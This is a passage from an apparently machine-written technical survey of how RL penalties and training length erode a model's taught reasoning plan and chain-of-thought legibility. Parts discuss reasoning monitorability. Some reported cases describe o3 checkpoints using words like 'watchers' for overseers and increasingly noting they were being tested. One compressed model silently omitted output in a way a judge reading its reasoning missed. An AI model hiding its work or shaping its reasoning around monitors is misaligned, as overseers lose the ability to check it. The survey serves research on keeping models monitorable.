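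NVIDIA's technical report *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained it on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following in eight successive runs, using K3 in the loss with β = 0.0001. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply, whereas training continued to improve after a reset. They reset the optimizer at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new reference contributed.

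Each reset also removes the penalty on past drift. Suppose that training in the first two-class case reaches its optimum at β = 0.1 before every reset. The planned share is 87% just before the first reset, and the new reference starts with that share. The next four stages end at 72%, 49%, 26% and 11%. Although β stays at 0.1 throughout, the five stages together have the same result as a single stage with β = 0.02.

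In theory, keeping the original reference and lowering β in steps can reach the same optimum as resetting the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried both methods with a learned reward model. Lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as resets. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to the refreshed penalty, which keeps the model close to the good region it has just found. That closeness helps preserve approved structure only if the new reference still has it. A developer can test a checkpoint's structure fidelity before making it the new reference, and keep measuring distance from the original supervised model afterwards.

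At the coefficient NVIDIA used, the direct penalty for dropping a plan would be tiny anyway. Removing the plan completely adds 3.0 nats of divergence, which lowers the reward by only 0.0003, while the success rate rises by 0.10. Even with K3 in the loss, the planned share in the first two-class case would settle at about 0.1%.

The penalty was meant mainly to keep training stable. Without it, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell sharply early in training. The small penalty reduced this fall, as did two other methods of encouraging varied output. The penalty did not stop the model from changing its output format when the reward required it. The starting model put its puzzle answers in a LaTeX box, even though the prompt asked for answer tags. After training, it did well on easy puzzles it had previously failed because of this formatting error, so part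 of the reported 54.8% gain on puzzles came from learning a new format.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

Some developers remove the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it as unnecessary, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point. A model trained with *DAPO* scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for one trained with ordinary GRPO. The paper divides this gain among five other changes and gives no separate result for removing the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in omitting the penalty.

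*DAPO* started from a base model, which had no approved reasoning structure to lose. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the case against the penalty often applies to such models, but that a penalty still helps when the starting model already writes coherent reasoning. A plan-trained model already does, and without the penalty, training could move it far enough from its starting point that it abandons the plan.

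### Direct tests on the form of the output

Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing whether a KL penalty preserves a solution format. They pretrained a model on solutions in two code formats and in ordinary language, then trained it with PPO on grade-school mathematics. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, the model switched almost entirely to one code format within the first pass over the problems. At β = 0.01, it preferred the same format but still wrote some solutions in ordinary language.

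Both runs reached similar single-attempt accuracy. Late in training, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell at the lower coefficient but stayed stable at the higher one, so the stronger penalty preserved some variety with little visible loss of single-attempt accuracy. The first column of the earlier table would predict almost total loss at β = 0.01 if the success gap were 10 points, but the gap here may have been smaller, or the run too short to finish the switch. The surviving format was also one of several learned in pretraining, whereas a developer who has taught an approved plan wants that plan to remain the main form.

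A small 2026 study of readability included experiments with KL coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1. Negative coefficients reward the model for diverging from the reference model, which could reveal whether it would develop useful reasoning that people can't read. The researchers used GRPO on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained only small add-on sets of weights. Each update typically used 128 questions with five responses each.

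With negative coefficients, the models often kept solving grade-school problems in clear language, then added long runs of random or repeated symbols. One response reached the right answer and continued with hundreds of punctuation marks. This was an easy way to earn the bonus for distance from the reference model without disturbing the reasoning. A single symbol to which the reference gives a probability of 0.1% and the trained model 99% adds 6.9 nats to the distance, more than twice as much as removing the plan from every response.

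The result also depended on the sampling temperature. In training runs at a temperature of 0.3, models with a coefficient of −0.05 often stayed fully legible through two passes over the problems, because the rollouts contained few unlikely tokens for training to reinforce.

They also tried positive coefficients with the penalty in the loss alone or in both the loss and the reward. Putting it in both made the models slightly more accurate but less able to avoid a common reasoning word, "determine", when told not to use it.

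High temperature could produce nonsense even without a reward for divergence. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for varied output, the model's reasoning in several runs gradually filled with stray words such as "Schedulers" while accuracy held steady or rose. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus prevented most of this on grade-school problems. In a longer run on a more varied set of about 64,000 problems, nonsense appeared at 1.5 even without the bonus, and some remained when the researchers sampled the trained model at a temperature of 1.

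Readable reasoning continued between the stray words, which the models seemed to ignore. The researchers judged this from the responses and did not test it by training a model on the same text with the nonsense removed. They describe some of their settings as unrealistic because developers don't normally reward divergence or combine such a high temperature with a bonus for varied output. The models were small and had not been taught an approved decomposition, so the study does not show whether a positive coefficient would preserve one.

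## Length penalties and token budgets

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so developers often train reasoning models to write less. A length penalty lowers the reward as the response grows. The reduction is the same whatever the tokens are for, so a plan's headings lower the reward as much as the same number of tokens spent checking a sum for the third time.

### The main forms

Let n be the number of tokens in a response, and R_out the outcome reward, as before. The simplest penalty sets a fixed price c per token:

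R = R_out − c · n.

A target budget penalizes responses for being too short as well as too long. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, told a model in each prompt how many tokens to think for, and rewarded it with

R = R_out − α · |n_target − n|,

where α, the price of each token of error, was 0.0003. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on random targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. On mathematics problems, its average length came within about 3% of the target, although this figure lets overlong responses cancel out short ones. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without a length target.

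A second version sets a maximum length instead. It multiplies R_out by α(n_target − n) + 0.5, clipped to between 0 and 1, so a correct answer earns 0.5 at the maximum length and more if it is shorter. This version matched the unconstrained model's accuracy.

A tolerance window of w tokens on either side of the target removes the penalty for small errors:

R = R_out − α · max(0, |n_target − n| − w).

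Other penalties apply only to correct answers. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used

R = R_out · (1 − α · σ(z)), with z = (n − mean) / standard deviation.

The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the correct responses to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, even a very long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one. After 100 steps of this training, a 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on grade-school problems and had similar accuracy. On harder competition problems, it used 16% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate.

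### What a plan's headings cost

Suppose the numbered plan adds 60 tokens of headings to a response. With a fixed penalty of c per token, the plan increases expected reward only if it raises the success rate by more than 60c. If the model succeeds 73% of the time with the plan and 70% without it, the break-even penalty is 0.03 / 60 = 0.0005 per token. Above that, dropping the headings increases expected reward even though the model then solves fewer problems.

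If a plan doesn't affect success, any positive length penalty gives responses with the plan less reward than responses without it. In the two-class illustration, where the plan lowers success by 10 points, a length penalty of 0.0005 per token widens the reward gap from 0.10 to 0.13, so a structure reward would need a weight above 0.13 to preserve the plan.

With a target budget, the headings' effect on the reward depends on the length of the rest of the response. If the rest is already above the target, the headings lower the reward by 60α. If it is well below the target, they raise the reward by 60α, as any other 60 tokens would. Inside a tolerance window, they don't change the reward.

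The effect of the correct-only penalty is harder to calculate because the penalty measures length relative to other correct responses. The table shows how far a plan must raise the success rate above 70% to offset the length penalty on its headings. The correct-only rows assume that half the correct responses have headings.

| Penalty | Gain in success needed |
|---|---|
| Target budget, α = 0.0003, response over the target | 1.8 points |
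| Target budget, α = 0.002, response over the target | 12 points |
| Tolerance window, response inside it either way | None |
| Correct-only, α = 0.4, lengths vary by 600 tokens (standard deviation) | Less than 1 point |
| Correct-only, α = 0.4, headings are the only difference in length | 18 points |

The last row would be the same if the headings took 6 tokens instead of 60, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the length differences. A correct-only penalty may therefore leave the plan intact early in training, when responses vary in length for many other reasons, and remove it later, once most of that other variation is gone.

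When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's own normalization magnifies a small fixed penalty on length, just as it magnifies a small structure reward. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time with or without the plan, about 66% of groups of eight contain only correct answers. Arora and Zanette avoid this second rescaling by not dividing the final reward by its standard deviation.

### Budgets that were too small

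The small 2026 readability study that tried negative KL coefficients also tested token budgets on its 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers hoped a tight budget would produce compressed reasoning that still worked but that people could not read. They used the target reward from *L1*, usually with α = 0.002, nearly seven times the original value.

A first run mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens. After 8,000 examples, the model wrote about 270 tokens when told to use 10, and was nearly as accurate as with the 500-token budget (86.5% against 88.8%). With the 500-token budget, it sometimes invented a second problem to use up the tokens.

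A longer run gave every problem a budget of 50 tokens. After about 30,000 examples, the model mostly wrote text of exactly 50 tokens that contained little useful computation. At this α, a correct solution of 550 tokens and a wrong answer of exactly 50 both earn zero reward. The researchers also noticed that on long runs the model kept refining its length even though this lowered accuracy, sometimes until the training reward fell too. GRPO's normalization may have contributed by magnifying the reward differences between wrong answers whose lengths differed by only one or two tokens.

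They then added a 50-token tolerance window and gradually lowered the budget from random values between 300 and 500 tokens to values between 0 and 200. The model finished at about 180 tokens per response, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. Its reasoning was not always coherent but was generally legible. It tended to plan its calculations in the thinking section and carry them out in the response, so some division between plan and execution survived despite the lower accuracy.

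The researchers found no good example of illegible reasoning that still worked, which they consider some reassurance about token budgets. The 50-token run is less reassuring about approved structure, because a reader could follow the text and still learn nothing about how to solve the problem.

Requiring more text may degrade the language of the reasoning. A commenter on the study described training a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast prediction markets. Its reasoning kept getting shorter, so the commenter penalized responses outside a range of lengths. A range of 600 ± 400 tokens gave normal reasoning, 1,000 ± 200 gave strange language, and a target of about 1,600 gave gibberish. This is only an anecdote, since the commenter was not studying language and had deleted the logs. The longer targets may have forced the model to fill space on questions where further reasoning did not help.

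### Reasoning that vanished without a length penalty

Reasoning can also disappear when nothing in the reward mentions length. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* rewarded models with the log-probability they gave to a reference answer after writing their reasoning:

R = log π(reference answer | prompt, reasoning).

This reward suits proofs, where a program cannot easily check the answer. Training also raised the probability of the reference answer directly, much as supervised fine-tuning does.

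On proofs, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning fell from 474 tokens to about 9, and a Qwen model's from 226 to about 5. Formatting alone takes 5 tokens, so almost no reasoning was left. The Llama model then predicted the proofs as well as one fine-tuned to write them without reasoning, with a perplexity of 3.04 for both. On problems with short answers, reasoning shortened early in training and then recovered, and the Qwen model's reasoning ended longer than it started, at 381 tokens compared with 222.

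The researchers looked for the cause by sampling 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 problems. Across all the proof samples, length and reward had a near-zero, slightly positive correlation. Within individual problems, however, shorter reasoning clearly went with higher reward. GRPO and similar methods compare responses to the same prompt, so only the within-problem correlation drives training.

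They tried two ways to keep the reasoning. One was a KL penalty, and the other charged for short reasoning by adding

r · min(n_reasoning − n_min, 0)

to the reward, where n_min was between 100 and 500 tokens. They set r to roughly cancel the reward that the model had gained by shortening its reasoning early in the original runs. Both methods prevented the collapse, but the stronger they were, the less probable the correct proofs became. A minimum length also does not make the model use the text it writes.

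Before training, the models predicted the proofs better without any reasoning. To address this possible cause, the researchers used a third method, first teaching the Llama model to write good answers after its own reasoning. Its chain of thought then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still did no better than supervised fine-tuning without reasoning.

These runs may have been too short. According to the paper, an earlier study that trained about ten times as long with a related reward did better than supervised fine-tuning on long answers. The reward in these runs also differs from a right-or-wrong outcome reward, which caused no such collapse on the short-answer problems. Still, the results show that reasoning can collapse even without a length penalty when it does not help predict the answer.

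### Penalizing segments instead of tokens

A token is a poor unit for deciding what to cut, because few single tokens are redundant on their own. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, penalized the number of segments instead. They split the reasoning wherever certain keywords suggested a new step, and sorted the segments into five groups by length. Their reward was

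R = R_out − α · Σ wₖ · zₖ,

where zₖ is how many standard deviations a response's count of segments in group k lies above the average for the same prompt, and wₖ is the weight of that group. The weights ran from 1.2 for the shortest segments to 1.0 for the longest, and α was 0.005.

The researchers first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on worked reasoning, then trained it with reinforcement learning on harder problems. This order resembles the one used to teach an approved reasoning structure, although here nobody had approved a particular way of breaking down the problems. The table shows results under Reinforce, a simpler policy-gradient method than GRPO.

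| Length penalty | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Segments per response | Share of segments in the shortest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 3,513 | 27 | Not given |
| Segment penalty | 64.7% | 3,477 | 21 | 63% |
| O1-Pruner (token-based) | 62.6% | 3,477 | 52 | 79% |
| LCPO (token-based) | 63.9% | 5,009 | 142 | 91% |

The token-based penalties broke the reasoning into many short pieces, and one of them made responses longer. Song and colleagues suggest that these penalties interfered with learning from correctness, and that the model maintained its accuracy by moving quickly through short steps. The version of LCPO they describe, named after the method in *L1*, multiplies the reward by a length ratio, so its result may not apply to the target-budget formula.

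The segment penalty itself cut tokens by only 1% under Reinforce and 6% under GRPO, with accuracy almost unchanged. It had a clearer effect on how the reasoning was divided, so it is relevant to approved structure even where the reduction in tokens is small.

The weights seemed to affect stability. When Song and colleagues reversed them to penalize long segments more heavily, accuracy under Reinforce rose faster and then collapsed. Accuracy did not collapse under GRPO with the same reversed weights. Since the weights differ by at most 20%, some of the difference between the Reinforce runs could be due to chance.

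For the numbered plan, a segment penalty would lower the reward for each numbered step, but not for headings unless they started new segments. The earlier response that merged the last two steps of the pens problem would receive a higher reward than the full solution, so the penalty would encourage coarser plans.

### A limit that tightens during training

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate length limit for each problem, 10% above the length of the shortest correct response the model has written so far. A correct answer within the limit earns a reward of 1, a longer correct answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0. The limit falls as the model finds shorter correct solutions, and it never rises.

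They also changed GRPO's normalization, dividing by the number of correct answers in the group instead of the standard deviation. This makes updates larger for problems that the model rarely solves, so that correctness takes priority on those problems.

Responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model became 65.5% shorter, and its accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 4.5% relative to the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter model's responses became 77.2% shorter, with a 5.3% gain in accuracy. Accuracy fell between about steps 100 and 150 of training, when the length limits were tightening fastest, and then recovered. Bian and colleagues did not compare these results with the same amount of reinforcement learning without a length reward, so the gains may come from the additional training rather than from shorter responses.

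The partial reward for long correct answers was essential. The table gives results for the smaller model on MATH-500.

| Reward for a long correct answer | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 |

When long correct answers received no reward, the model learned to write very short responses that were mostly wrong. With standard GRPO normalization and a reward of 0.5 for long correct answers, responses were longer and accuracy was 77.4%.

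Such a limit could train the model to stop writing plans. If the shortest correct solution has no headings and takes 400 tokens, the limit is 440, and the same solution with 60 tokens of headings earns only half the reward. The plan would then have to double the success rate to make up for the lost reward. The headings fit within the 10% margin only when the shortest solution has at least 600 tokens, so plans would disappear first on easy problems, where solutions are shorter.

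A lucky guess could do more damage, because one short correct guess sets the limit for the rest of training. Suppose that guessing succeeds 40% of the time and a full solution succeeds 70% of the time but always exceeds the new limit. Guessing then earns an average reward of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for solving after the length penalty. Allowing only solutions that pass the structure check to set the limit would prevent both problems, if the check can reject empty plans.

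### Repetition and approved steps

Length penalties are meant to remove repetition, and the *ExpThink* results suggest that they can. Hesitation words such as "wait" and "but", some of which JetBrains penalized directly, fell by 78.8%, while the number of text blocks in the reasoning fell by 63.1%. The remaining blocks had about 43% fewer such words on average, so the model did not shorten everything equally. But Bian and colleagues counted blocks by line breaks, so the counts don't show whether the missing blocks were repeated checks or distinct steps.

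A step can help a reader follow the solution even if it isn't needed to reach the answer. A length penalty removes such steps as readily as it removes repeated checks.

The outcome reward only partly protects steps that the model needs. In *Side effects of length penalty in rl*, Feron and a co-author trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with the correct-only penalty. They then asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs instead. With 100 attempts per model, the 95% interval for the drop is about 1 to 19 percentage points. When the researchers told the trained model to work step by step, it checked each word again, so training had changed its default method without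 removing its ability to use the old one.

In a second test, models had to turn one method in a piece of code into a separate function and return all the code. The most heavily compressed model often stopped before copying out the later methods, which needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method needed an edit, performance fully recovered. The model had omitted only text that was already in the prompt, but its reasoning did not mention the omission, and a judge model that read the reasoning could not detect it.

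Shorter reasoning was more open in at least one respect. Feron and a co-author gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint. In cases where the hint changed the answer, more strongly compressed models acknowledged relying on it more often. Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, but they counted any mention of the hint, even when the model claimed to ignore it. Under the stricter test, acknowledgement rose in Arora and Zanette's own models too. Feron and the co-author could not explain the increase, and shorter answers alone accounted for less than half of it in their most compressed model.

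Developers can check what a length penalty removes by separately counting planned items, the steps that carry them out, and repeated steps on problems of fixed difficulty. They could also exclude the approved headings from the token count, up to a limit such as 60 tokens, so that the plan doesn't add to the penalty. Without the limit, the model could avoid the penalty by moving all its reasoning into the headings. None of these experiments tested such an exemption.

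## How long and how hard to optimize

A structure that survives a short run may not survive a longer one. Developers therefore need to know how much reinforcement learning a taught structure can take, but "more RL" can refer to several different quantities:

- **Update steps** count how many times training changes the model's parameters.
- **The learning rate** sets how far each step moves them.
- **Rollouts per prompt** set the size of a GRPO group. Going from 8 to 16 raises the chance of sampling a form used in 1% of rollouts from 8% to 15%. It makes the average push on the plan less noisy but hardly changes its size.
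- **Total compute** also depends on the size of the model and the length of its responses, so it can grow without any extra steps.
- **KL travelled** is the distance from the starting model. A developer who keeps replacing the reference model, as ProRL does, has to measure this distance from the original.
- **Passes over the data** count how often training returns to the same problem.
- **Problem difficulty** affects which rollouts succeed, and so what training reinforces.

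### Why step counts from different runs are not comparable

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong and colleagues trained most of their models for 800 steps, with 2,048 rollouts per step (128 prompts with 16 rollouts each). The small 2026 readability study described earlier typically used 640 rollouts per update, so 800 of its updates would produce as many rollouts as 250 of Xiong and colleagues' steps.

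A "step" can mean one batch or one parameter update. Xiong and colleagues split each batch into two mini-batches, and training software usually updates the parameters once per mini-batch, so their 800 steps would contain about 1,600 updates.

The number of passes over the data differs even among their own runs. In 800 steps, a model trained on their 5,000 mathematics problems would see each problem about 20 times, compared with 5 or 6 times for a model trained on all 18,600.

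The same number of training steps can affect reasoning structure differently. Qwen kept reasoning in Korean through 2,000 steps of training on grade-school mathematics, but mostly stopped when researchers added harder problems.

### Time until half the plans are gone

The two-class illustration shows how the time to loss depends on the starting share of plans and on how much the plan lowers the success rate. If Δ is that gap in success, which was 0.10 in the original example, integrating the earlier equation from a starting share q₀ down to one half gives

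T = [ 2z₀ + exp(z₀) − exp(−z₀) ] / Δ, with z₀ = log( q₀ / (1 − q₀) ).

For a model that initially produces plans in 95% of rollouts, z₀ is 2.94 and exp(z₀) is 19, so T = (5.89 + 19 − 0.05) / 0.10, or about 248.

| Starting share of plans | Time to 50%, gap of 0.10 | Time to 50%, gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 133 | 664 |
| 95% | 248 | 1,242 |
| 99% | 1,082 | 5,409 |

These are model units, not training steps. If each training step moved the log-odds half as far as one unit does, 248 units would take about 500 steps. If each step moved the log-odds a twentieth as far, 248 units would take about 5,000. The conversion depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and how updates to other text affect the opening of a response, and it can change during a run.

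The benefit of a higher starting share also depends on the form of the update. Starting at 99% instead of 95% multiplies the time to the halfway point by 4.4 here, but by only 1.6 under the replicator dynamics of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar.

A developer could avoid the conversion by measuring the decline in the run itself. Suppose the share of plans falls from 95% to 92% in 200 steps. Extrapolating in a straight line, the share would reach 50% after another 2,800 steps. Under the two-class model it would take only about 380, because the decline speeds up.

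That forecast is very sensitive to sampling error, though. With 500 test prompts, a measured 92% is compatible with a true share of 90% or 94%. Even if the developer knew the starting share exactly, the remaining time would be about 230 steps if the true share is 90% and about 1,130 if it is 94%.

### Early gains and later plateaus

Training does not always make reasoning less informative. Xiong and colleagues studied two models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, that had already learned to write long chains of thought from examples. They trained separate copies on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or combinations of these, rewarding correct answers and a required format. They tracked g-mean², which measures how well a reader can detect influences on the model's answer from its reasoning.

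The table gives gains on science, code and general-knowledge tests, averaged over both models. The passes over the data are calculated from the batch size and the number of training problems.

| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further change, steps 300–800 | Passes over the data by step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four domains | +0.15 | +0.09 | 5.5 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 | 7.5 |
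| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 | 20 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 | 20 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 | 28 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 | 20 |

The further change is measured from the best early checkpoint, so the mathematics models still ended up above their starting level. Picking the best of several noisy checkpoints also tends to exaggerate the early gain and make later progress look smaller.

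Xiong and colleagues attribute the full mixture's stronger late gains to its diversity. Less repetition could also explain some of the difference, since the mixtures that kept improving most also repeated each problem least. Separating the two explanations would require a single-domain dataset as large as the mixture.

Changing the data late in training can also raise the score. The researchers took models trained for 600 steps on everything except instruction following and trained them for another 600 steps on instruction following alone. The 4-billion-parameter model reached a peak g-mean² of 0.639, compared with 0.542 for 800 steps on the original mixture, and the smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420. These models trained for 400 more steps in total, but the small late gains in the table suggest that more steps on the original mixture would not have raised the score as much.

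Accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. It kept rising in most of these runs, but it correlated only weakly with g-mean², and the sign of the correlation varied across models and subjects.

The starting model and the measure also matter. Yu and colleagues found that on many tasks, answers came to depend less on reasoning under outcome rewards. But when they first trained a model on a small set of good reasoning examples, that dependence rose during reinforcement learning.

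### Longer responses and harder problems

Xiong and colleagues also varied the maximum response length while training the smaller model on mathematics for 400 steps. Average g-mean² was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although the longer limits gave slightly better task performance. They suggest that a longer limit encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, but the two results are compatible because Guan and colleagues varied how long a finished model reasoned, not the length limit during training.

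Problem difficulty had a larger effect. The researchers sorted training problems by how many of 16 attempts had succeeded earlier. After 400 steps, average g-mean² was 0.39 for a model trained on easy problems (8 to 16 successes), 0.36 for a mixed set and 0.21 for hard problems (1 to 8 successes). On mathematics tests, the model trained on hard problems scored 0.06.

They argue that hard problems give too few successes to sharpen the model, meaning to concentrate its probability on fewer responses. The arithmetic of GRPO supports this. If one rollout in 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so the update makes an unusual response more likely. If 15 succeed, each gets +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.87, so the update strengthens what the model already tends to do.

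Sharpening was associated with higher g-mean² in most of the tests. On medical questions, the smaller model's entropy and g-mean² had a correlation of about −0.82 across checkpoints. Sharpening could help or hurt an approved structure, because it would entrench a plan that most successful rollouts contain but would entrench an unplanned form just as readily.

Both models also scored lower on harder science questions and larger logic puzzles. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide in reasoning quality, which improved substantially early in training on problems the model could learn but stayed low on many of the problems it could not, even when training used only the easy ones. Average reasoning quality could therefore improve while reasoning on the hardest problems stays poor.

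### Illegible reasoning in released models

Some released reasoning models write text that people can't follow. A 2025 study tested 14 models on difficult science questions without answer choices and used a judge model to score how illegible each part of the reasoning was. Ten were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, two Qwen models and six Claude models. All except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning before giving a readable answer. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegibly, so the study names reinforcement learning as the likely cause. The problem was worse later in a response and on harder questions.

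The study also tested whether QwQ, one of the Qwen models, was using the illegible parts of its reasoning. It cut the reasoning off at the point where the text became illegible and made the model answer immediately. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%. This suggests that something after the cut was useful, but not necessarily the illegible text, because the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later. Interrupting a model can also lower its accuracy by itself.

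In another test, the author sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions. The correlation between legibility and correctness within each question averaged close to zero (0.061), so illegible reasoning did not seem generally better for solving problems.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 now look unreliable. Outside companies host this model, and their settings can affect what it writes. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the experiment on 100 questions with a different host, using the same code and judge.

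| Result for DeepSeek-R1 | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the original responses were most illegible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the answers from the second host. The original deployment had probably damaged the model's output.

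The study's author accepted this criticism and said the paper does not support some of its conclusions. He added that the judge had given some readable but difficult reasoning too high a score. He still finds the evidence that models used the illegible text interesting, and thinks the Qwen results may depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of that. The study compared finished models, so it can't show how the amount of reinforcement learning affects legibility.

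### Frontier training runs

In a December 2025 study, OpenAI tracked g-mean² through two of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. The average rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that training at that scale did not materially degrade monitorability, but noted that the evidence came from only two runs and that much larger ones might still degrade it.

The average hid declines on some tasks. For example, on science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the reasoning became shorter and monitorability fell. The model could answer these questions without much written reasoning, so one would expect an optional structure to disappear here first. Some apparent declines are not real, as Guan and colleagues showed by correcting their own result for deliberate wrong answers.

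For the same study, OpenAI also trained a series of models with pretraining compute varying by a factor of about 100, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often come close to a larger model's capability while being easier to monitor. Using more compute for longer reasoning can therefore make a model easier to monitor, while using it for a larger model can make monitoring harder. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

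A stable average can also hide changes in what words mean. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning that produced its o3 model, before any safety training. At first, the model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later checkpoints used them more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. The researchers had to read many responses to notice these words because they are ordinary English.

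The model also began to reason more about how people were testing it. In alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning does not explain the wider pattern, because in one test the model reasoned increasingly about oversight while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

This is the clearest evidence of semantic drift during a frontier run. But it comes from one model, and it doesn't separate the effect of the number of updates from the effects of the run's other conditions. The model also had no approved decomposition, so the researchers couldn't measure the loss of one.

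OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Shorter reasoning is probably not the whole cause, since the model's system card reports lower monitorability at most response lengths (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

OpenAI did not isolate training duration as the cause. The two models differ in other ways, including their pretraining data and how their outputs were graded during reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, describes another possible cause. Part of Astra's network passes its results through the same layers repeatedly, which lets the model do more processing without writing it down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that if monitoring becomes harder,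 it will be for reasons that don't depend on such changes in architecture. The Astra result therefore shows that monitorability can fall from one frontier model to the next, but it does not show that longer training lowers it.

### Whether drift is the default

Researchers disagree about what these cases mean for future training. Some expect outcome training to change the meaning of a model's words unless developers act to prevent it. They think the likely result would resemble private notes, whose abbreviations and special uses of words gradually stop making sense to anyone else, rather than a new language invented from nothing. An outcome reward does nothing to keep the model understandable, and o3's terms did change meaning as its training went on.

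Others think the strangest examples reflect particular training recipes. They point out that o3's reasoning is much odder than that of most models, including some that are more capable or probably had more reinforcement learning. If OpenAI used o3's reasoning to train later models, those models would have inherited any similar language, so it would not count as independent evidence. On this view, a good set of initial examples might be enough to keep later reasoning legible.

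They also argue that some apparently new shorthand comes from human writing. On long puzzles, DeepSeek-V3.2 drops verbs and shortens names. It seems to be imitating how people take notes rather than responding to its length penalty, because the shortened text can use more tokens. "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and one shortened passage took 92 tokens but would have taken 89 if written in full.

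This is good evidence against an optimized code in that model, but weaker evidence against drift. Repeating a useless word is also inefficient, yet a model can start doing it because the reward doesn't discourage it.

The readability of other companies' models is also inconclusive evidence, because developers rarely disclose everything they do to the chain of thought. Anthropic's models, for example, write clear English, but Redwood Research noted that graders had access to their reasoning in some episodes. Training on earlier models' reasoning may also have kept it readable. Opponents can fairly reply that a theory is hard to test if hidden countermeasures can explain every readable model.

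One researcher who studied o3 attributes its changes of meaning to capabilities training, and its most extreme repetition mainly to the safety training that followed. If this is right, the finished model's odd text is a poor measure of what outcome rewards alone did.

It is also unclear whether the problem fades in later models. Some observers see strange language less often in recent models, but an evaluation by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found non-Latin script in 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% of GPT-5's. The non-Latin words often made sense in context, so the increase in language mixing doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning became less meaningful.

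Smaller experiments, where researchers control the reward, show modest losses. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training for correctness alone lowered a judge's legibility score by 2.1 points from the starting model, while training for faithfulness alone raised it by 1.5. These results are consistent with a tendency to drift, but not with inevitable collapse. The o3 checkpoints make it hard to attribute drift merely to safety training. The evidence is still too thin to call large changes of meaning the default, because no one has published a comparison of frontier-scale runs that differ only in their starting examples or in the pressure on their reasoning.

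### What a scaling law for structure would need

A scaling law would predict how much structure remains after a given amount of optimization, much as Gao and colleagues predicted the rise and fall of their gold reward. To be useful, it would have to predict the results of a longer run from shorter ones. None of the experiments described here provides enough data for that.

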